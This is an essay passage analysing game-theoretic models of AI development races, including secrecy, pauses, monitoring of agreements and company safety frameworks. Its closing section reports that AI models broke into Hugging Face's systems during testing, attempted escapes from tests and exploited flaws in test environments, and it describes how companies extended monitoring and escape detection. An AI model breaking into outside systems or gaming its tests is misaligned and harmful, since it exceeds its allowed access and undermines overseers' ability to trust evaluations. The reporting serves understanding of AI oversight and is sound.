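Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In equilibrium, its safety level is c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is

1 − μn / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

if μ is less than en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

In the example with two teams, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. The weakest teams take almost no precautions, and the strongest possible team chooses 75%, the level every team chose when none of them knew anything about capability. Knowing their own capability therefore makes almost all teams less careful, which doubles the risk to 50%. Weak teams cut safety the most because a cut harms a team only if it would have won anyway, and a team that knows it is weak probably wouldn't have.

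If every team knows every capability, the result depends on Δ, the best team's advantage in capability over the next. When the leader's safety level is s, the second team can win by cutting its own to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can take that much care and no more without tempting the second team to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and an advantage of 0.3, the leader's AI would be only 30% likely to be safe. The overall risk is

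1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

if μ is less than e. If μ is larger, one has to add (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)μⁿ), because the leader is sometimes so far ahead that it can take full precautions with some advantage to spare.

The table applies these formulas to four races.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
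| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In this model ignorance is always safest, but whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on how much skill matters (μ) and on the enmity between teams (e). In the third race, public knowledge is slightly safer because, with low enmity, a moderate advantage is enough for the leader to take full precautions. In the fourth, private knowledge is safer because skill matters more. With private knowledge, a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which requires all n teams to be weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μⁿ. With public knowledge, a disaster requires only that the best two teams be close, and the chance of that falls much more slowly, as 1/μ.

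These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two countries. If one country's score is higher by D, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−mD)), where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With D at 0.3, that chance is 57% when m is 1 and 95% when m is 10. They find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is high. Otherwise, countries compete less when they discover that they are far apart, and this benefit outweighs the harm from discovering that they are close.

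Knowing more about a rival would have helped in the race for the atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. So the model of Armstrong and colleagues is a weak argument for secrecy in general, and they add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust. Trust matters because lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the teams know. They suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on aims or merging.

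### What a single choice leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, class this model among static games, in which developers make decisions once and for all. After a team picks its safety level, it can't slow down in response to seeing a rival do so, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's own model can.

A team in the model also can't learn anything about its design. If it wants a 75% chance of safety, it chooses that number. A real team has to spend months checking, may find that the checks remove little risk, and never knows exactly how much risk is left. If it skips the checks, it also loses evidence that might have alarmed it enough to stop. For the same reason, the finding that knowledge is dangerous may not hold for every kind of knowledge. A team that learned it was about to finish might become more careful, because the danger would no longer seem remote.

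The model also limits the values that teams can put on each outcome. Since e can't exceed 1 and a disaster is worth 0, a disaster can never be worse than losing to the most hated rival. A team that thinks human extinction is far worse than coming second would take more care than the model predicts. The percentages in the table therefore show the direction of competition's effect and are not forecasts.

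### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a longer race in which developers choose between SAFE and UNSAFE every round. In the main example, playing SAFE costs 1 unit a round, while UNSAFE costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. The players divide 4 units of income each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. A player who always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings, and a player who plays UNSAFE half the time has half that probability.

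Han and colleagues simulate a population in which players tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than assuming that players work out an equilibrium. Some players always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others start with SAFE and then repeat their opponent's previous move.

In a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 units a step, so the income hardly matters. Two players share the prize whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but unsafe players finish v times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. On average, they therefore earn v(1 − p) times as much per round as two safe players, so both would do better if both were safe when p is above 1 − 1/v.

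But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Against opponents who are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe player wins a quarter of the prize on average and an unsafe one three-quarters, before allowing for speed and disasters. Safety therefore spreads through the population only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). With v at 1.5, the two limits are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, the players would all be better off if everyone were safe, but the population becomes unsafe. Copying the opponent doesn't solve this, because the unsafe player gains half a step in the first round and the copier never catches up.

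In a race of a million steps, the prize adds only a hundredth of a unit per round, so players care about their regular income. Safe play usually wins, especially if unsafe players risk being caught and losing their income for the round. If unsafe players are caught half the time, safe play spreads however small p is. Han and colleagues point out that safe play can be too cautious, because when p is below 33%, players would earn more on average if everyone took the risk. The researchers therefore suggest that regulators might sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races.

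That may be good advice for products whose failure ruins only the company that made them, but it doesn't apply to a launch that could kill people outside the race, because the calculation counts only the players' earnings. The difference between short and long races is more useful. An AI company that expects to sell products for decades has a lot to lose from a scandal. If it comes to believe that a decisive AI is two years away, it has entered a short race and has less reason to be careful at the time when a mistake would matter most.

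In these simulations, any player may compete with any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, limited who competes with whom. The results barely changed when they arranged the players on a grid, so that everyone had the same number of competitors. But when they gave a few players many competitors and most players only a few, unsafe play became much less common in both short and long races. They conclude that regulators might influence a whole industry by concentrating on a minority of its members.

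### How people behaved in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a version of this game online. Pairs of strangers acted as companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose either SAFE, which moved them forward 1 step, or UNSAFE, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. UNSAFE also earned more immediately, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won a prize worth £2, or both shared it if they were tied.

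A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose UNSAFE in half the rounds had a 30% risk.

The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people did not play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with one of 60%. Players chose UNSAFE 56.4% of the time in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group. Also contrary to expectation, people's general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

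The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum risk later, and its players chose UNSAFE 64.0% of the time. The lower risk may not explain this rate, because 69% of these players came from South Africa, compared with 23% of those in the group with a 60% maximum. After the researchers allowed for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in how often the two groups chose UNSAFE was no longer statistically significant.

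The clearest pattern was players following their opponents. In the main analysis, the odds that a player chose UNSAFE were between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. A player who would otherwise choose UNSAFE half the time would then choose it 65% to 70% of the time. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. In a model that allows for these differences, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

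The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, is weaker still. Players who were further ahead were less likely to choose UNSAFE only when both players had just chosen SAFE. Even that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When the player had just chosen UNSAFE and the opponent SAFE, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play.

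These players differ from AI developers. They were 28.5 years old on average, played for about 20 minutes with a few pounds at stake, and had no employees, regulators or reputations to consider. Two other differences affect the result more directly. Following an opponent was unusually easy because players could see exactly what their opponent had done and how risky it was, while a developer has to guess. And a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A developer whose launch could harm everyone might take more care, or might take less because most of the harm would fall on other people. The experiment gives some evidence that people act recklessly when their opponent does, but it can't show how strongly an AI company would react.

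### The number of competitors

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams usually take less care when there are more of them. Adding teams can instead reduce the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ (the importance of capability) of 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. In the short races of Han and colleagues, more players always reduce safety, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who ignores safety and wins.

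In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread across more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a firm will suffer from another firm's catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

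Suppose a firm values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe win at 0 and a catastrophe at −2. If the firm stays out, its rival races alone with a 30% risk of catastrophe, which is worth −0.6 to the firm. If it joins, the extra haste raises the risk to 40%, but the firm has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Joining is worth −0.5, so the firm joins. Its rival reasons the same way, and both end up worse off than if neither had raced, which would be worth 0. This may help explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

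Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a small market, it makes AGI safer, because firms that expect to benefit from AGI spend some of them on safety. In a market above the critical size, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore help in a crowded industry but do harm in one with two or three firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that mergers, or a cautious public project, could also improve matters in some circumstances.

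A year earlier, Polborn (2025) had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In the model, players compete in an activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown limit. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. Merging five developers into three would therefore not necessarily make a launch safer. If the most reckless developer remains and is just as reckless, the others may have no more freedom to be careful than before.

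### When self-interest favours stopping

However, a developer or a country does not always gain by racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider two countries that can either race towards superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. A country that pauses may still get there first, and its system will be safe. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and in a catastrophe both countries lose C, which can be much larger than 1.

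Suppose the countries are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and technical uncertainty is low. If one country pauses, the second can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing. By the paper's formulas, the second country should still pause if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If its rival is racing, it should pause only if a catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

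Below 1.6, both countries race, and above 8.9, both pause. Between these limits, each country does best by doing what the other does, so both could end up racing even if both would rather pause. Both limits fall if losing is less bad, for example to about 0.8 and 5.9 when a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0.

When one country is more capable, its caution can give a more reckless rival a better chance of winning. Suppose the leading country would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause, since it will probably win anyway. The other country should race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

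The weakest part of the argument is the 15% risk estimate. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys that asked AI researchers other questions. In one, between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, while typical estimates for extinction are about 5%. None of these figures measures the extra risk from racing instead of pausing, and no calculation leads from them to 15%.

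The answer depends heavily on this number. The next table keeps the speed gained by racing the same and changes only the risk. (In the paper's own formulas, a lower risk would also mean a smaller gain in speed.)

| Risk if a racing country wins | Pause if the rival pauses when C is above | Pause even if the rival races when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 | 171 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
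| 30% | 0.3 | 3.1 |

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible, because opinion polls, open letters and new government institutes since 2023 suggest that people take the harm from losing control more seriously. But two governments could agree that a catastrophe would be terrible and still disagree about how likely racing is to cause one. Suppose a government thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as winning would be good. If it puts the risk from racing at 5%, it should pause whatever its rival does. If it puts the risk at 1%, it should pause only if it expects its rival to pause too.

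## Whether a developer that pauses can expect its rival to pause

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be "very hard". Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask when one developer's decision to stop would lead another to stop.

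Karnofsky, who had compared developers to people racing across a minefield, argued in 2025 that many of them do not want to slow down. If he is right, some rivals would carry on even if they could see a pause and were sure it would last. Hassabis and Amodei may still have meant what they said, since neither claimed to speak for the whole industry. But nobody had offered them such a pause, so they could say it without having to act on it.

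### When each firm can see the other stop

In the model, two firms develop a dangerous technology. Each advances at the same speed until it stops, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone, and it ends when both have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

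Let g(a, b) be the proportional rate at which a firm at level a raises its profit by advancing, when its rival is at level b. Let λ(a) be the hazard at level a. If the rival stands still, the leading firm should keep advancing as long as g is greater than λ, because it is raising all its future profits faster than it is risking them.

The two firms start at the same level and reach level t at time t. At some time, λ(t) catches up with g(t, t). If one firm stops then, the other sees it and stops too, because continuing alone is no longer worth the danger. The first firm can predict this and is better off if both stop than if both continue, so neither firm goes past this point.

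Development also can't end before λ(t) reaches g(t, 0), the gain from advancing for a firm whose rival has made no progress. The model assumes that a more advanced rival never reduces what a firm gains by advancing, so the last firm still developing gains at least g(t, 0) by continuing. The firms won't both stop earlier either, since each would do better by continuing after the other had stopped.

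For example, suppose better products raise each firm's profit by 10% a year, and a firm that is level with its rival gains another 20% a year by taking its customers. The hazard of a disaster starts at 2% a year and doubles every year. It reaches 30%, the sum of the two gains, after 3.9 years, so neither firm continues beyond then. A firm whose rival had never started would stop after 3.2 years, because it would already have most of the customers and so have less to gain. Development therefore ends between 3.2 and 3.9 years, and the chance of a disaster by then is between 21% and 33%.

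If the firms could make a binding agreement to stop together, neither would expect to take the other's customers. They would stop when the hazard reached 10%, after 2.3 years, with an 11% chance of disaster. Being able to see each other stop is therefore less useful than an agreement. All these dates are based only on the firms' profits, and anyone who counted the lives of people outside the firms would want to stop sooner.

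Real pauses are easier to reverse than pauses in the model. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the upper limit no longer holds if firms can restart, because threats to resume could keep both racing beyond it. The same threats could also help both firms stop early, since each would know that breaking the pause would restart the race.

The danger may also continue after both firms stop, if the systems they have already built remain dangerous. A firm then considers only how much danger its next step would add. It should stop when its proportional gain is less than the yearly rise in the hazard divided by the sum of the hazard and the firm's discount rate. A higher existing hazard weakens the case for stopping, because the firm has less of a future to protect. Suppose the gain is 30% a year, the discount rate is 10% and the hazard is rising by five percentage points a year. The firm should stop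 if the hazard is now 5%, because 5/15 is 33%, but continue if it is already 10%, because 5/20 is 25%.

### When news of a stop arrives late

A developer usually can't see when its rival stops. Suppose each developer learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. During that delay, the developer that stopped falls behind, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing. If the average delay is long enough, both may race until disaster, since neither would gain by stopping alone.

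Fudenberg and Koh calculate the critical delay for a case in which the hazard is constant and already high enough that each firm would stop if it knew the other would. Let g be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and ρ the discount rate. The critical average delay is

(λ − g + b) / (ρg).

In their example, g is 50%, b is 25%, ρ is 10% and λ is 1, so disaster would come after one year on average. If those are yearly rates, the critical delay is 15 years, because racing is worth only 1.2 years of current profit, while a safe stop by both firms is worth ten. Even a one-in-sixteen chance that the rival notices before disaster strikes is enough to make stopping worthwhile. If the race were less dangerous, the rival would have to notice sooner. With λ at 0.6, the critical delay would be seven years.

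If the delay is shorter than this, both firms eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop first. A firm that holds out gains only the progress it makes before it hears that its rival has stopped, and both face the danger while it waits. So if firms learn quickly when a rival stops, holding out for long is not worth it. Under some further conditions, as the delay gets shorter, the extra distance the firms travel shrinks roughly in proportion.

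### When the rival may never stop

Each firm may also suspect that the other will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy", but a firm that thought the danger was tiny would behave the same way. Karnofsky's view of the industry therefore implies that a developer is quite likely to face such a rival.

Let trust be the probability that a rival is rational, meaning that it understands the danger and would stop if the other did. The result depends on which of three levels trust has reached:

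- With low trust, both firms always race until disaster. Stopping is too likely to leave a firm behind for nothing.
- With medium trust, two rational firms can both stop on an agreed date, but they can also both race. Each does best by doing what it expects the other to do, and neither is willing to stop first.
- With high trust, a firm gains by stopping first if it expects its rival to hold out. Two rational firms could still race forever, but the maximum chance of this falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational. Doubling the odds cuts it to a quarter.

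Faster detection can make things worse at first. The table uses the same figures as before, with about an 8% chance that a rival is rational.

| Average delay in noticing a stop | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| 3 years | Both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| 1 year | Always race until disaster |
| 4 months | One may stop first; at most a 66% chance that they race forever |

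If news of a rival's pause takes three years to arrive, a firm that has agreed to stop cannot sensibly wait for confirmation first, because it would probably cause a disaster in the meantime. With a one-year delay, waiting becomes tempting, so both firms wait and neither stops. With a four-month delay, a rational rival would follow so quickly that stopping first is worth the risk.

In this example, the trap disappears if each firm thinks its rival is at least 12% likely to be rational. This threshold is low only because disaster is so close. Still, the example is a reason to be wary of inspections that are good enough to make each firm wait for the other's results but too slow to make either willing to stop first.

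### Two kinds of information

In *Racing to Ruin*, learning quickly that one firm has stopped usually helps firms stop, because the other can still stop in reply. In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, knowledge of capability made teams less careful. The two findings don't conflict, because a team that knows its rival's capability learns only how close the race is, and the firms in *Racing to Ruin* already know from the start that they are evenly matched.

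Inspectors would ideally confirm that a developer had paused without revealing how good its systems were. That may be difficult, because records of computing power and training runs are evidence of both. Coe and Vaynman, whose work Gan (2026) discusses in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argue that arms control agreements are rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can also threaten a country's security.

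### When a worse disaster doesn't deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the risk of a disaster, however severe, is not enough to make developers hold back if the disaster would hurt them all equally, whoever caused it.

Suppose that launching first wins a prize worth 10, the loser gets nothing, and either developer's system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each of them 100. Launching is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12. A developer with no rival would do better to wait, which is worth 0. But if a rival is certain to launch, waiting is worth −20, because the developer faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. It therefore launches. If the disaster cost 1,000, launching would be worth −192 and waiting −200. The difference would still be 8, because the developer faces the same expected loss from disaster either way.

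The paper calls the conditions under which developers launch despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". A worse disaster enlarges this region because developers would expect a loss from launching under more conditions, while waiting would be no more attractive. The paper also predicts that smaller disasters would fail as warnings, since the prize for launching first would remain.

However, the cancellation depends on the rival being certain to launch. In the example where a disaster is a loss of 100, launching is better than waiting only if the rival is more than 60% likely to launch when the developer waits. With a loss of 1,000, the threshold rises to 96%. A worse disaster therefore does deter a developer that sees a real chance that its rival will wait. The paper acknowledges that others have found mutual restraint to be stable before a race begins, but its own result applies once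 a race is under way and each side assumes the other will rush. Giving developers some reason to doubt that their rivals will launch is therefore important.

The paper's two remedies change the payoffs. One makes a developer liable for the harm its launch does. With two developers, the total harm is twice what each suffers, so the liability has to equal that total. Nobody could collect it after human extinction, but the paper argues that it would still deter unsafe launches, because a developer can't tell beforehand whether a failure would cause extinction or only very expensive damage. This argument is less convincing for a developer that expects either complete success or extinction.

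The other remedy is to make the winner share the prize. In the example, if the winner had to give its rival half, a developer would do no better by launching first than by letting its rival launch, and both would prefer that neither launched. Someone would have to enforce the sharing against a company or country that now had a very powerful AI.

### How long an agreed pause can last

Two countries that have agreed to pause might each still gain by advancing in secret, so the agreement works only while each has time to discover the other's secret progress and respond. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how long such an agreement would work. It uses the same 18-month scenario as his work on when to pause for safety research, and adds a second country six months behind the first.

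The follower gets about four-fifths of its early progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, this help fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader could therefore pause alone for a year and keep its lead. In Gan's simulation, a year-long solo pause reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 80%, when both countries race, to 29%, provided the leader uses the year for safety research. If both countries pause for the year, the risk falls only slightly further, to 27%, so whether the follower joins a short pause makes little difference.

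A joint pause can last longer, and one of 24 months would cut the risk to 7% if the danger ends when the first country completes its AI. If the second country then completes its own, the risk after the same pause is 79%. A pause thus has the same weakness as launching first, because both depend on the first safe system protecting everyone from the next one.

The agreement becomes harder to keep as time passes. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find cheating would therefore find it in time if it began on the first day, but too late if it began a year later.

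Whether the countries keep the agreement depends on what they stand to gain. In Gan's main example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, a race at 1, and cheating at 3.2 if the other country doesn't respond. If the other country catches the cheating in time, the result is a race. Cheating therefore has no advantage when the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Monitoring can deter cheating without being very reliable, although at that threshold a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

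This requires more monitoring when there is less time to catch a cheat. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. With the costs Gan assumes, the countries can afford enough monitoring only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months, which is until month 18.9 of the pause. The table shows how this date changes.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
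|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

The last row suggests that an agreement is hardest to reach between close rivals, who also have the most reason to race. Gan notes that halving the cost of monitoring would allow even these countries to start a pause. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any period in the table. Growing computing power shortens the time to respond, so a treaty that also limited new chips could hold for longer.

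These dates are only illustrations. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and other choices change the answer a great deal. When he uses the scenario's own risks, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. The follower would know this, so the agreement would not deter it from cheating until safety research had made a race less deadly. The agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

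Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In his simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader pauses for a full 36 months, the leader still finishes first because it does research much faster once it restarts. If the follower cared only about finishing first, it would gain nothing by cheating in this way, and the leader might be able to pause for longer than the table suggests.

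### How much of the haste comes from competition

Companies in the same country could in principle accept a common rule from their government. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares such a rule with a race between three companies, using the same 18-month scenario. In the race, each company puts half of its computing power into making its AI more capable. A rule that maximised the companies' combined payoff would cut this share to 0.06%. Development would then take 69 months, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

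Gan attributes the extra speed to competition for a commercial prize and to each company counting only its own losses from a catastrophe that would ruin all three. If the competition ended first, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between 75% and the risk under the common rule. If the companies first began to count one another's losses, the risk would fall to 33%, and ending the competition would close the remaining 39% of the gap. Competition's share of the gap therefore averages 65% across the two orders. The average would be 44% if full-speed development had only a 25% chance of catastrophe.

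These percentages depend on an assumption about how hard companies race. Gan set the strength of competition so that the model would produce the 50% research share he had assumed, which means competition accounts for whatever the other forces can't. The model also gives every company the same estimate of the danger, so it leaves out the developers Karnofsky had in mind, who might hurry even without competitors.

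The model directly estimates how companies would respond if one of them slowed down. If one company cut its research share to 0.06%, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, because each would have a better chance of winning the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe. The overall risk would fall to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies.

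When one of three companies slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without it. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. Gan's main example is exactly on this boundary, so the others would barely react to a small slowdown and would slow down noticeably only in response to a large one.

Gan finds that open publication would also slow the race to its pace under the common rule, if every company published every discovery immediately. Nobody could then get ahead by working faster. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some work private, and their published discoveries would help foreign rivals too. A careful developer that published everything might help a careless one finish sooner.

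### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six American companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed an AI safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The agreement contains nothing about slowing down.

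The accord calls for four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team, and then an outside auditor or evaluator, should check that these controls work. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

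The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though it allows that its measures might later become law. Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

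Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because it sets no penalties and leaves each company with the same incentive to move fast. It could still reduce risk by making companies do more safety work. In his model, if all three companies raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, they also race harder, and the risk falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the risk would be 4%. The model may exaggerate how much harder they would race, because companies in it earn nothing from serving customers and so lose nothing by moving that computing power into research.

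The accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so it gives them no direct way to see whether a rival has stopped. But the outside auditors could be well placed to confirm a pause if the companies allowed it, and the companies could propose one at their regular meetings. Competition law may be an obstacle. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement between competitors to hold back their products would presumably raise more.

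## What AI companies have promised and done

The companies that signed the White House accord made no promises about how fast they would develop AI. Some of them had already written their own rules about when they would stop, but most of these rules let a company continue if a rival doesn't stop. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work several times, which gives the first real evidence of how long a leading developer will wait when competitors are close behind.

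### Rules about rivals

The oldest and most generous promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. The company said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no condition for competing again. Such a promise lowers the rival hazard for the leading project and gives it more people to check its design. However, it covers only rivals that OpenAI considers careful, so it would not help in a race against a reckless one.

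OpenAI's principles of April 2026 no longer include this promise, according to Euronews (2026). Sam Altman, who runs the company, had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. On that view, there would be no single winner for OpenAI to step aside for. But sharing it broadly could also increase the number of developers able to launch.

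Under the April 2025 version of its main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a High level of a dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently" reduced the risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. The delay ends when the company's leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee, accept that the safeguards are good enough.

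OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

This makes most sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, a better-guarded one adds little danger. It makes less sense for a system that might act against people on its own, because each such system is a separate danger. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

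Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has changed more. In 2023, the company committed to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In 2024, it added that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Under that version, Anthropic would delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, so losing the lead could end the delay even if the danger remained. Bostrom similarly suggested that a leader could use its lead to take precautions, but he doubted that anyone could tell who was ahead.

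Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a danger threshold can be generally released only after a governance body accepts a written argument that it is safe enough. The first version, in 2024, also allowed for pausing development if the protections weren't ready. In February 2025, the company added that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

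METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared safety policies across the industry in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies include commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the protections against them. These commitments are useful, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves what counts as "sufficient", "significant" or "adequate", so a rival couldn't predict from the policies how long one of them would wait.

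### The first pauses

The pauses of 2026 mostly affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for high scores. The model practises in "environments", which consist of tasks and the tools for doing them.

| When | What the company stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | About a month |
| By August 18 | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
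| By August 31 | Anthropic paused higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| September 20 | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for its two-week pause. In July, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while being tested. The company then found early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. During the pause, it attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which models used tools. The monitoring needs roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold while researchers studied smaller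 ones.

Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused some of its training for several weeks after incidents in July, and had also stopped cyberattack tests of unreleased models. In the meantime, its engineers built a detector that blocks attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. They also searched the records of recent internal tests and found that models had exploited mistakes staff had made in setting up the test environments, but had not harmed any outside system.

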